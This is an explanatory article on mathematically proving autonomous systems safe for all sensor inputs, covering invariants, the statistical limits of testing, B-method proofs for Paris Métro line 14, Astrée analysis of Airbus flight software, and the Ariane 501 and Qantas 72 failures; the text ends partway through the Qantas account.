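# Proving an autonomous system safe for every possible sensor input

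## What it means to prove a system correct for every sensor input

An autonomous system, such as a driverless train, an autopilot or a self-driving car, senses its surroundings and acts on what it senses without waiting for a person to approve each action. Makers of these systems establish safety largely by testing them in many situations, counting the failures and fixing the problems they find. Each test covers only the situation that someone tried, so some engineers and AI safety researchers hold that a system on which lives depend should come with a proof that it behaves correctly for every possible sensor input. People have attempted such proofs for driverless trains, airliner software and self-driving cars, and there is a proposal to extend them to general AI.

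Such proofs are a form of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. A computer program usually checks the steps. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use formal verification. According to Wing, its advantage is that nobody has to test inputs one by one, which would be impossible to finish if there were very many or infinitely many. If the property does not hold, the attempted proof can produce a counterexample, a concrete case in which the system fails, and so show the designers what to repair.

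### The parts of a proof

Formal verification starts from a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must never do, and a system model, which is a mathematical description of the machine or its program. Verifying a machine that moves through the world also requires an environment model, which describes everything outside the system that the proof takes into account, such as how far a sensor may err, how well the brakes grip and whether obstacles move. Wing writes the task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system model M, operating in the environment E, satisfies the property P.

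The environment needs its own symbol because the system and its environment affect each other. A command to brake changes the speed, the speed changes the distance to the obstacle, and the distance changes the next sensor reading. Engineers call the system and its environment together the closed loop. "The robot never hits the wall" is a property of the closed loop. "The program outputs *brake* whenever the reading is 11.5 m or less" is an open-loop property because it concerns only one component's output for given inputs, not what happens next.

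A safety claim about the closed loop has this form:

for all x₀ in X₀, all e in E and all t ≥ 0: x(t; x₀, e) is in S

Here x is the state of the closed loop, such as its position and speed, and X₀ is the set of permitted starting states. A single e is one complete history of what the environment does, including every sensor error and gust of wind, and E is the set of all histories that the environment model allows. S is the set of safe states. The formula means that from every permitted start, the state is safe at every moment, whatever the modelled environment does.

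The formula contains no probabilities. In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), a review of proof methods for "cyber-physical systems" such as cars and drones, Fulton and Platzer defend leaving them out. They argue that a designer who ignores a disturbance because it occurs only 5% of the time cannot argue that the system is safe, since the disturbance may still occur at some point on a long drive.

A finite proof can cover infinitely many histories by reasoning about the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can get into from its permitted starting states. The safety claim is true exactly when this whole set lies inside S. Computing the set exactly is often impractical, and for some systems impossible. Engineers therefore work with an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some that the system never enters. If the over-approximation lies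 inside S, so does the reachable set. This method sometimes raises a false alarm, because the over-approximation can include an unsafe state that the real system never reaches.

One way to obtain such a set is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The set of states that satisfy it therefore includes every reachable state.

### A robot that brakes before an obstacle

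Suppose a robot drives at 10 m/s straight towards a fixed obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. It reads its range sensor every 0.1 seconds, and each reading is within 0.5 m of the true distance. When should it brake?

A body moving at speed v and slowing at a rate b stops after v²/2b metres, which here is 100/10 = 10 m. The robot travels another 1 m between readings, and the sensor may show 0.5 m more than the true distance. The rule is therefore that the robot brakes once the reading is 10 + 1 + 0.5 = 11.5 m or less, and keeps braking until it stops.

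The calculation makes the rule plausible, and we can prove it with an invariant. The invariant is d > v²/10, where d is the true distance to the obstacle in metres. It means that the robot has more distance left than it needs to stop. The invariant holds at the start if the robot sets out more than 10 m from the obstacle and takes its first reading immediately. Two kinds of step can follow.

The robot drives on only after a reading above 11.5 m. Since the sensor errs by at most 0.5 m, the true distance is then more than 11 m. The robot covers 1 m in the 0.1 seconds before the next reading, so the distance stays above the 10 m it needs to stop from 10 m/s, and the invariant still holds.

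If the robot brakes, d shrinks at the rate v, and v²/10 shrinks at the rate (2v/10) × 5, which is also v. The difference between them is positive when braking begins and stays constant, so d remains greater than v²/10 until the robot stops. Since v²/10 is never negative, d stays positive and the robot never touches the obstacle.

This invariant is a loose over-approximation of the states the robot can reach. It includes a robot standing still 40 m from the obstacle, although a robot that starts farther away and follows the rule always stops with 0 to 2 m to spare. These extra states do not invalidate the proof.

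A slightly worse rule shows how a proof differs from a test. Suppose the designers had chosen a threshold of 11.4 m. At a true distance of 10.95 m, the sensor may show 11.45 m. The robot then drives on, takes its next reading at 9.95 m, brakes, and hits the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s. This single counterexample refutes the rule. If sensor errors are spread evenly over their range and the readings fall at random points along the approach, such a collision happens in one approach out of 200, so testers would probably find it. With a threshold of 11.49 m, it happens in one out of 20,000, and a thousand test runs would most likely miss it. An attempt to prove the invariant fails at the same line for both thresholds.

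Fulton and Platzer analyze a more complex version of the problem, in which the car can accelerate as well as brake, reacts within a fixed time, and is always subject to an arbitrary disturbance between two known limits. Their condition for safe braking replaces the braking rate b with b minus the largest disturbance. For the robot above, a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s² would lengthen the stopping distance from 10 m to about 11.1 m. They state the safety claim as a formula in a logic built for programs that interact with physics. The formula is true only if the car is short of the obstacle in every reachable state. They add that the guarantee holds as long as the equations describe the environment accurately.

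### Three meanings of "every input"

"Correct for every sensor input" can mean three different things, and the robot satisfies them to very different degrees.

"Every sensor input" can mean every value that the interface can carry. If the range sensor reports distance in centimetres as a 16-bit number, there are 65,536 possible values, from 0 to 655.35 m. One can prove, or in this small case check value by value, that the program always outputs *brake* or *continue*, never crashes, and outputs *brake* for every value up to 1,150. This is an open-loop property of the program alone, so it holds whatever the condition of the floor, the brakes or the sensor. For the same reason, it does not rule out a collision. If the sensor is stuck at 300 m, which is a legal value, the program correctly outputs *continue* until the robot hits the wall.

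If the sensor can deliver any legal value at any time, one can prove the absence of collisions only for a robot that does not depend on the sensor, such as one that never moves. Any useful proof about the closed loop therefore has to restrict what the sensor may report. This restriction is the input envelope, the set of readings, with their ranges and rates of change, over which the property is claimed to hold.

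"Every input" can also mean every reading consistent with the environment model. The invariant established safety in this sense. It covers infinitely many sequences of readings, including the worst ones, provided that each reading is within 0.5 m of the truth, that readings arrive every 0.1 seconds, that the obstacle stands still and that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² without delay. For Wing, the first question in verifying a machine-learned model is which data "for all" should range over. She points out that a learned model works only for certain kinds of data and that nobody wants to prove a property for all conceivable data, so somebody has to specify which data count.

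Proving that a robot is safe for every sensor input does not prove that it is safe in every state of the world, though someone who hears "proved safe" is likely to think so. Suppose the floor is icy and the brakes deliver only 2 m/s². In the worst case, the robot begins to brake 10 m from the obstacle while moving at 10 m/s. It needs 25 m to stop, so it reaches the obstacle at √(100 − 2 × 2 × 10) = √60, or about 7.7 m/s.

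The proof is still valid. It established that *if* the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and the other assumptions hold, the robot does not hit the obstacle, but the braking assumption is false on ice. The sensor was not at fault, since every reading was within 0.5 m of the truth. Until the robot braked, the readings were the same as they would have been on a dry floor, so a program checking them for anything unusual would have found nothing.

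Turning a claim about the model into a claim about the world requires a further premise, that whatever will actually happen is among the histories in E. Evidence for that premise comes from measurement and experience, not from a better proof technique. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) makes the same point about cars. Verification can guarantee safety only for a specified operating environment (the "operational design domain"), and its results are meaningful only if the models are faithful to the real system. In the paper's experiments, a car given the same scenarios in a simulator and on a test track behaved in broadly the same way but followed significantly different paths. The paper recommends writing specifications as contracts that separate what a component may assume about its environment from what it must deliver. For the robot, 5 m/s²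 of braking belongs among the assumptions, where someone who knows about the ice can see it.

### Why engineers ask for proof

Testing on ice would have revealed the problem, but no one did it. The case for proof rests on failures that testing would take too long to reveal, and the classic figures supporting it come from aviation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies aircraft system failures by severity. The worst are "catastrophic" failures, which would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers of large aeroplanes, requires the average probability of each catastrophic failure condition to be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause one. The older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, derives this figure by allowing one catastrophic failure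 per ten million flight hours across all systems and dividing that allowance among an arbitrarily assumed hundred or so failure conditions. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that if one system just meets the limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems.

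If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that a system's true failure rate is no worse than a target of λ, one needs a failure-free test long enough that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives T = 2.996/λ, or roughly 3/λ, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, this means three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 340 years. For a target of one failure in 10,000 hours, a single copy running day and night would need less than four years.

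Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, made the argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argued that software can have a failure rate, even though it does not wear out and is either correct or incorrect, because it receives a random stream of inputs and a faulty program fails when an input triggers the fault. They then took a stricter target than the FAA's, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, and calculated the expected wait for a single failure. It was ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

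Most of their paper rules out ways around this result. One is to measure how fast a program improves as its programmers remove faults, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six faults had reduced one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the target once the 23rd fault was removed, but finding that fault alone would take several hundred thousand years.

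The other way is redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of the program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, coincident failures were far more frequent than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. No feasible test can establish independence for very reliable programs. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, engineers could run a system for 100 years without seeing a coincident failure, conclude that the versions were independent, and overestimate its reliability several hundredfold.

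Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using a different theory of probability. They asked what someone who began with no opinion about a program should believe after watching it run without failure for some time. By their calculation, the chance that it will run as long again without failure is one half. This person must therefore watch a billion hours of failure-free operation to have even odds of seeing a billion more. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the program has even odds of running for a million without failure only if they, in effect, already believed this before testing. The developers' good record adds little support for such a belief. By similar reasoning, a method that has succeeded in ten out of ten projects still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing in the eleventh.

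Regulators have responded by not requiring developers to demonstrate a failure probability for software. The FAA uses probabilities only for causes of failure that can be analyzed statistically. For design mistakes in complex systems, it relies on development assurance, a disciplined process of reviewing, checking and testing. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini criticized the authorities for requiring a very low failure probability and, since nobody can demonstrate it, certifying by some other, insufficient method.

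Proof is attractive here because it does not depend on accumulating hours of testing. Testing without a failure can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, whereas a sound proof that a program meets its specification rules out a whole class of failures. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler), another NASA Langley paper, concludes that life-critical computers require formal mathematical methods, and that these methods are workable only if engineers design the system for them from the beginning.

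Neither of the 1993 papers shows that a proof can establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate. Butler and Finelli concede that no experiment could show whether formal verification or redundancy produces the more reliable system at this level, so the choice must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiment. Littlewood and Strigini note that people and tools make mistakes in proofs, though better tools can reduce them. They see a more serious weakness in the fact that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, while the product has to work in the real world. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on (2011), they found their basic message still valid and complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

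They also proposed accounting for the gap by estimating the probability that the proof's assumptions hold and conservatively assuming that the system fails whenever they don't. If one approach in 10,000 takes place on ice, the robot's proof can't support a collision risk lower than about one in 10,000 per approach, however perfect the program. To claim one in a billion, somebody would have to show that ice is that rare. By the rule of three, this would take three billion approaches, all on dry floors, which is as impossible as testing the software that many times.

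The exchange can still be worthwhile. Digital programs behave discontinuously, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. A tiny change in input can turn a correct answer into a disastrous one, so engineers cannot protect a program with a safety margin as they would a bridge. Braking power, however, is a physical quantity that engineers can measure and bound, so they can allow for the worst case. If they assume braking of only 2 m/s², the same derivation gives a threshold of 25 + 1 + 0.5 = 26.5 m, and the proof also covers the icy floor. On a dry floor, a robot using this threshold stops at least 15 m short of every obstacle.

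## Driverless trains: proof in an environment built to be predictable

The robot's designers could allow for an icy floor only by assuming weaker brakes. A metro operator can also change the surroundings, because it controls the track, signals and platforms as well as the trains. The driverless Paris Métro line 14, which opened in October 1998, combined this control with a mathematical proof of the software that keeps its trains apart.

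### How RATP came to require proof

RATP, the public operator of the Paris metro, had learned from an earlier system how much testing could miss. That system, SACEM, enforces speed limits on the suburban line RER A and contained more than 60,000 lines of code. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that concerns about the code arose before SACEM entered service, so engineers reconstructed it in a mathematical notation with the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. They found and corrected about 20 unsafe scenarios. *B* (Pelhate, 2001), a presentation by the head of RATP's safety software workshop, adds that SACEM entered service a year late.

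RATP required the B method for line 14, then known as Météor. Abrial had devised the method so that programmers could construct a program and its proof together, whereas the static analysis of flight software examines finished code. Development in B begins with an abstract specification, which lists the data, an invariant that the data must satisfy and the operations that may change them. Programmers then refine this specification by replacing it step by step with more concrete versions. In a typical step, as *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) explains, they introduce new variables and a "linking invariant", a condition that ties the new variables to the old ones.

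Each step produces proof obligations, the statements that must be true for the new version to do only what the old one allowed. A tool called Atelier B generates these obligations and proves most of them automatically, and people use it to prove the rest. The last version is simple enough for a translator to turn into ordinary code.

### A refinement step: one train per block

Suppose a line consists of blocks, and no two trains may be in the same block. The specification can use a function pos that gives the block of each train. Its invariant is:

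pos(t) ≠ pos(u) for any two different trains t and u

The only operation handles a request from a train in block a to enter block b. The program may always refuse, but it may grant the request only if no train is in b. The first proof obligation is to show that granting a request preserves the invariant. It does, because the train moves into an empty block and the other trains stay where they are, so all trains are still in different blocks.

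The refined program does not store pos. It keeps a table, occ, with one entry per block, and follows this rule:

if occ(b) = FALSE, set occ(b) to TRUE and occ(a) to FALSE, and grant the request; otherwise refuse

The linking invariant is that occ(pos(t)) = TRUE for every train t, so the table shows every block that contains a train as occupied. Programmers have to prove that the program grants a request only when the specification allows it. If occ(b) is FALSE, the linking invariant rules out a train in b, so the specification allows the move. They also have to prove that the linking invariant still holds after the move. It does, because the entry for the moving train's new block is TRUE. Only the entry for a has changed to FALSE, and the specification's invariant guarantees that no other train was in a.

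The linking invariant requires the entry for every occupied block to be TRUE, but the entry for an empty block may be TRUE as well, and the program then refuses a safe move. Because the table over-approximates the occupied blocks, railways use sensors that fail in the same direction. A track circuit detects a train electrically when its axles connect the two rails. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier, 2017) notes that a circuit that fails falls back to "occupied". The fault delays traffic but does not send a train into an occupied block.

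The example treats a move as instantaneous, although a real train occupies two blocks while it crosses from one to the next. The proof of line 14's software did not cover timing either. Pelhate writes that B applies to sequential code that runs without interruption, and that it does not cover real-time behaviour or the underlying system software.

### The size and record of the line 14 proof

The proved software locates trains, supervises their speed, calculates how far each may go, applies the brakes and communicates with the signals and platform doors. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as over 115,000 lines of B, with 27,800 proof obligations. The tool proved more than 90% of these automatically, and people had to prove the other 8.1%, or about 2,250. Pelhate reports 86,000 lines of generated code in the programming language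 Ada, while Bonvoisin gives 150,000. For the later driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, developers wrote 183,000 lines of B and proved only 3.3% of 43,610 obligations by hand.

On both projects, the developers replaced unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, with proof, and tested only the integrated system. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that these tests, trials on the line and more than 20 years of operation revealed no bugs in line 14's proved software. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes a slightly more reserved assessment from 1998, when a RATP manager described the software as "almost perfect the first time".

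CLEARSY makes Atelier B, and much of the published record comes from the company, its customers and its partners. Ter Beek and colleagues, one of whom works at CLEARSY, know of no published account of a railway project that failed with formal methods, but suspect such failures happened and received little publicity.

Even a record with no head-on collisions is far too short to demonstrate the usual target of one per billion hours. If the line's original 19 trains had run day and night from 1998 to 2020, they would have accumulated about 3.6 million train-hours. By the rule of three, that many hours without a collision would support a failure rate no worse than about one per million hours.

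### Sensors and surroundings

A train on a known track needs only a few kinds of sensor reading. Its position is given by its distance along the line and the settings of the switches it crosses. The interlocking is the equipment that locks switches and clears signals. Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*, describe the following readings for a modern system, along with the conditions its safety proof relies on.

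| Reading | Source | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Track occupancy | Track circuits | No circuit reads "free" with a train on it |
| Position at fixed points | Transponders (beacons) on the track | Each transponder has a unique identity, and trains detect it only within known limits |
| Distance and speed | Wheel-rotation sensors on two axles, and accelerometers | Every wheel slip causes a change in acceleration too large for a change of gradient to explain |
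| Switch position | Interlocking | No switch moves in a locked zone |
| Messages between computers | Radio | Nobody forges a message, and the computers allow for the longest delay |

Automated metros often add the state of the platform doors to the readings in the table. A controller opens these doors only when they line up with the doors of a train, and the rest of the time they keep passengers off the track. This matters for the proof because none of the readings in the table would reveal a person on the track. A track circuit, for example, reacts to axles. The model assumes that nobody is on the track, and the builders make this true by keeping people out instead of adding a sensor for people and trying to prove something about it. Metro builders can construct their operational design domain rather than just declare it, as carmakers do.

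### Proving the whole system

The line 14 proof shows that the program meets its specification, but not that the specification is sufficient to prevent collisions between real trains. Preventing collisions also depends on brakes, wheels, signals and staff, so engineers use Event-B, an extension of B, to model the entire system.

CLEARSY applied it to New York's Flushing line, where the supplier Thales was installing automatic control on trains that still have drivers. CLEARSY set out to prove that trains cannot collide, derail on an unlocked switch or exceed the speed limit. The central property is that each train always has a protection zone within which its brakes can stop it, and that these zones never overlap and contain no obstacles or unlocked switches. The engineers proved that this property is an invariant, meaning that it still holds after every event that changes a zone, such as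 a signal clearing ahead of a train or the system releasing the track behind it.

The proof relies on many assumptions, from the weakest braking force to what a driver does after a breakdown. CLEARSY collected them in a "book of assumptions" in plain English, which records who is competent to confirm each one and how to check it on the finished system. Sabatier and Burdy report that half the work went into finding the reasoning with the designers, a third into the formal models and proofs, and a sixth into writing and proofreading.

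Writing an assumption down precisely can show that it is slightly false. Suppose a dispatcher cancels a route just as a train approaches. The signal turns red, and the interlocking keeps the switch beyond it locked for longer than a train needs to stop. The safety argument depends on two assumptions, that a driver who has not yet passed the signal can see it and that the interlocking detects any train that has passed it. On the real line, the driver loses sight of the signal shortly before reaching it, and the track circuit begins shortly after it. If a train stops between these two points, the driver cannot see the red light, and the interlocking may unlock the switch ahead because it does not detect the train. The engineers concluded that the circuit has to begin very close to the signal.

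Déharbe and colleagues found an unstated assumption about timing in Octys, the system with which RATP automates existing Paris lines. Because a failed track circuit reads "occupied" and holds up traffic, Octys has a backup that tracks trains by computer. The interlocking then treats a section as free if either the circuit or the backup reports it free. The relay in a circuit takes about 0.2 seconds to report a train, and the backup takes longer. If the delay is too long, the interlocking can briefly fail to detect a train and may unlock a switch ahead of it.

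How long is too long? Take two adjoining sections. The interlocking sees the second as occupied at most Tmax after the front of the train enters it, and sees the first as free no sooner than Tmin after the rear leaves it. The train stays visible if the second section shows as occupied before the first shows as free. Between the front entering one section and the rear leaving the other, the train travels its own length. This takes at least the length of the shortest train divided by the maximum speed, so the system is safe if:

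Tmax − Tmin ≤ minimum train length / maximum speed

For a 75 m train at 20 m/s, the limit is 3.75 seconds. If the difference were 5 seconds, the train could be invisible for 1.25 seconds. The actual values in Octys satisfied the condition, but the condition was missing from the design documents, so an engineer could later have changed a delay without knowing that safety depended on it.

### What stays outside the proof

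The Flushing proof covers the algorithms but not the program code, and it leaves out injuries from fire, smoke, electrocution or assault. Platform doors also do not guarantee an empty track. A worker may leave a tool on the track, or somebody may enter the tunnel, and the track circuits would still show the track as "free".

The model covers wheel slip only up to a bound. The Flushing trains measure rotation on one free-running axle and one that has brakes but no motor, so the two are unlikely to slip together. If both slip too gradually for the accelerometers to detect, the true position can drift outside the calculated range, and the proof no longer applies. Sabatier and Burdy also discuss the assumption that an axle without a motor never turns faster than the train's speed requires. This assumption can fail if a train slows sharply on a slippery rail. The engineers judged such cases unrealistic.

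That is a judgment about probability, which the proof cannot supply. Sabatier and Burdy conclude, as Littlewood and Strigini do, that each assumption must fail less often than the accident is allowed to occur. Railways check this with separate studies of equipment failure.

Maintenance can also make an assumption false. Suppose technicians grind a worn wheel until it is 2% smaller and forget to update its diameter in the computer. Over 500 m, the computer will overestimate the distance travelled by about 10 m. Unless the error margin covers this, the system may release track that the rear of the train still occupies.

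Errors in track data have the same effect. In December 2019, a high-speed train crossed a switch at La Milesse in western France at 165 km/h, although the limit was 100 km/h. The train control system had displayed a limit of 170 km/h, which investigators traced to an error in its data, according to ter Beek and colleagues. The train had a driver, but driverless trains rely on the same kind of data. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, explains that the proved software for the San Juan metro contained assumptions about the track layout that engineers had to check separately.

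Checking such data has become a standard use of B's mathematical language. Engineers write each requirement as a logical rule, and a solver searches the data for violations. In an early test at Siemens, engineers gave the solver deliberately corrupted data in which they expected three errors, and it found four. Engineers still regularly use formal methods for other railway equipment. Ter Beek and colleagues list the verification of a family of RATP interlockings between 2024 and 2026, and a project for the French national railways that began in 2023 and is still running.

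*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes an attempt at CLEARSY to speed up writing rules for the European Train Control System. The language model Claude drafts the rules, a solver checks the track data against them, and people review the drafts. The checks have already rejected one scenario generated by the model that was correctly formatted but had illegal content. Human review is still necessary because a solver can show that the data satisfy a rule, but not that the rule expresses what the standard requires. The team catalogued 147 rules from the standards. The available track data are enough to check 43 of these, and the team had formalized 22 of those 43. Checking the other 104 requires full decoding of the transponder messages, a simulation of the on-board computer or knowledge of how staff operate the line.

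## Airliner flight software: proof over declared sensor ranges

Aircraft designers can state which values each sensor is able to report, although they cannot control an aircraft's surroundings as a metro operator controls its track. Airbus engineers use these ranges to check finished flight-control software with a tool called Astrée, which covers every combination and sequence of readings within them. Of all the attempts at proof, this comes closest to literally covering every sensor input. However, Astrée proves only that the software never performs an illegal operation, such as dividing by zero.

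### Carrying ranges through a program

Astrée is based on abstract interpretation, a theory that the computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. For each variable at each line of a program, Astrée computes a range that contains every value the variable can have there. If no value in the range can cause an error at that line, no run of the program can. Otherwise, Astrée raises an alarm, which may be false because the range can include values the variable never takes.

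Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe an example from Airbus. Two input registers, p and q, can each hold any whole number from 0 to 65,535. If either number is below 25, the program outputs 9,216. Otherwise it calculates:

460,800 / (p + q)

When the program reaches this line, both numbers should lie between 25 and 65,535. Their sum then lies between 50 and 131,070, so the line appears safe from division by zero, and its result lies between about 3.5 and 9,216. These few calculations on the end points cover more than four billion combinations of readings. A later line could also safely store the result as a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767.

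Astrée nevertheless raised an alarm, and it was genuine. The program read each register twice, once for the comparison and again for the division. A register can change between two readings, so p and q may both be at least 25 when the program compares them and 0 when it divides. Astrée therefore has to use the full range again for the second reading, and the sum can be anything from 0 to 131,070. A tester would find this error only if both registers dropped to zero in the instant between the comparison and the division.

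Loops require an extra step in the analysis. Flight-control software repeats one large loop, typically every 10 milliseconds. For example, suppose each cycle replaces x with 0.9x + s, where x starts at 0 and the sensor reading s lies between 0 and 20. The range of x is 0 to 20 after one cycle, 0 to 38 after two and 0 to 54.2 after three. The upper end approaches 200 without reaching it, so an analyser that followed the cycles one by one would never finish. The analyser instead tries larger and larger ranges from a fixed list. The range 0 to 100 fails because 0.9 × 100 + 20 = 110, which is outside the range. The range 0 to 1,000 works because the next value is at most 920. "x is between 0 and 1,000" is therefore an invariant, meaning that it holds however long the loop runs.

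Ranges alone are often too crude, because they ignore how variables depend on each other. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues) describes a program whose output follows an input between −128 and 128 but can change by only a limited amount per cycle. The output never leaves the input's range, but an analyser that tracks each variable separately cannot find any limit for it. Astrée also tracks sums and differences of pairs of variables, which lets it prove that the output stays between −261 and 261. That is about twice the true range, but precise enough to rule out an overflow.

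Digital filters, which smooth sensor signals, were harder to analyse. Each new output depends on earlier outputs, and plotting each output against the one before it gives a spiral. A rectangle drawn around the spiral turns and shrinks slightly at each step, so one of its corners always sticks out of the previous rectangle, and the analyser never reaches an invariant. The developers added ellipses to Astrée because an ellipse of the right shape stays inside its previous outline after each step. This removed a large number of false alarms.

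The tool also has to allow for rounding. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* shows a short program that adds 1 to a large number, subtracts 1 from the same number, and prints the difference between the two results. The answer should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728.

### The analyses of the A340 and A380

École Normale Supérieure, a Paris university, began developing Astrée in November 2001. Two years later, the tool proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors. It analyzed 132,000 lines of C code in 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. The developers then extended it to the A380, and Airbus applied it at the end of 2004, a few months before that aircraft's first flight on 27 April 2005. Monniaux and Miné (2019), in *Verification of Control System Software*, report that the A380 analysis took 14 hours and produced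 no false alarms. A presentation by Cousot (2007) gives the size of the A380's flight-control code as a million lines.

The absence of false alarms matters because people have to investigate each alarm by hand. If 1% of operations caused a false alarm, a program with 100,000 operations would produce 1,000 of them. To reach zero, the developers spent three years fitting Astrée to the first family of Airbus programs, and the engineers who use it still have to tune it for each program.

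*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by Souyris and Delmas, describes this tuning for a program of about 200,000 lines. Each analysis took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Changing how Astrée guesses ranges for loops reduced these to 327. Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that looks up values in a table, and when the engineers told Astrée to analyze each part of the table separately, only 11 alarms were left. Some of these were genuine, including the division described above, and the engineers eventually reduced the number to zero.

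Every alarm had to be explained, because one error can hide another. Suppose a program writes to entry i of a table with four entries, and i can be anything from 0 to 10. Astrée raises an alarm at that line, then continues the analysis as if i were valid. In a real run, an invalid i could cause the program to overwrite another variable with zero. A later line could then divide by that variable, and Astrée might raise no alarm there.

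Astrée works this well only on programs that run their tasks in a fixed order and never request extra memory while running. France's research funding agency, ANR, describes a successor for software whose tasks can interrupt each other. After four years of development, the successor could analyze 1.6 million lines of Airbus code, but it raised many alarms.

The proof covers many run-time errors, including division by zero, numbers too large for their type, access outside a table and invalid memory addresses. These errors matter because a program's behaviour after one is undefined. But a program could pass the analysis without an alarm and still respond to every command by moving the elevator (the tail surface that pitches the aircraft up or down) the wrong way. Souyris and Delmas write that the absence of run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". Airbus checks other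 properties separately, such as the longest time a program can take to run and the accuracy of its calculations.

### Who vouches for the ranges

The proof is open-loop, meaning that Astrée has no model of the aircraft and assumes only that every reading lies within its declared range. This assumption makes the proof easier and also stronger in one respect, since it covers sequences of readings that no real flight could produce.

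Engineers can declare the full capacity of each input register as its range, as in the division example, so that the proof holds for every value the interface can carry. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues write in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* that well-designed software should be able to accept any such value, because sensors fail. Engineers can also declare narrower ranges based on physical limits. This reduces false alarms, but the proof then covers only inputs within those ranges, and somebody has to know that the ranges are right.

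The declared limits can also include running time. For the Astrée analysis, the Airbus engineers specified that the main loop runs at most 3,600,000 times, or ten hours at 10 milliseconds per cycle. The analysis includes this limit because rounding errors can build up. Cousot and colleagues show a calculation whose result would stay between −20 and 20 in exact arithmetic. With rounding, Astrée can guarantee only that it stays within about ±30.7 over those ten hours, and the guaranteed range grows if the program runs longer.

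The tool does not check these declarations. Bertrane and colleagues warn that engineers should review them with the greatest care, since the results are sound only for runs in which the declarations hold.

### Ariane 501: a value outside the assumed range

The best-known failure of such an assumption happened before Astrée existed. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 m. The official account is the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

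The fault was in the software of the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion. Engineers had reused this software from Ariane 4. One line converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. The original developers had looked for conversions that might overflow. They protected some but left others, including this one, unprotected because they judged that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

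They were right about Ariane 4. Ariane 5 follows a different path after launch and gains horizontal velocity much faster, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The conversion was part of a calculation that was useful only before lift-off, but the error shut down the unit. The backup unit, running the same program on the same motion, had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side.

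An interval analysis would have flagged the conversion if somebody had declared Ariane 5's velocities, or no limit at all. With Ariane 4's velocities, it would have proved the conversion safe, and the proof would have been valid. The program was the same in both cases, so a proof of this kind has to be repeated, or at least its ranges reviewed, whenever software moves to a new vehicle. According to Monniaux and Miné, the French research institute INRIA was asked in response to the accident to design an analyser for such errors, which later became the commercial product PolySpace.

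### Qantas flight 72: false readings marked as valid

On Ariane 501, a number was too large for the program. A false reading can also cause an accident without triggering a run-time error, as happened on 7 October 2008 on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported its findings in *In-flight upset* (2011).

The A330 has three units that report, among other things, the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing loses lift, so the flight-control computers lower the nose. While the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, and marked the false angles of attack as valid. It had probably labeled the value of one quantity as another. The other two units worked normally.

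To guard against a single faulty unit, the computers compared the three angles and normally used the average of the first two. If either of these differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but not if another arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers stopped using the stored value. Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers accepted a false angle and pitched the aircraft down.

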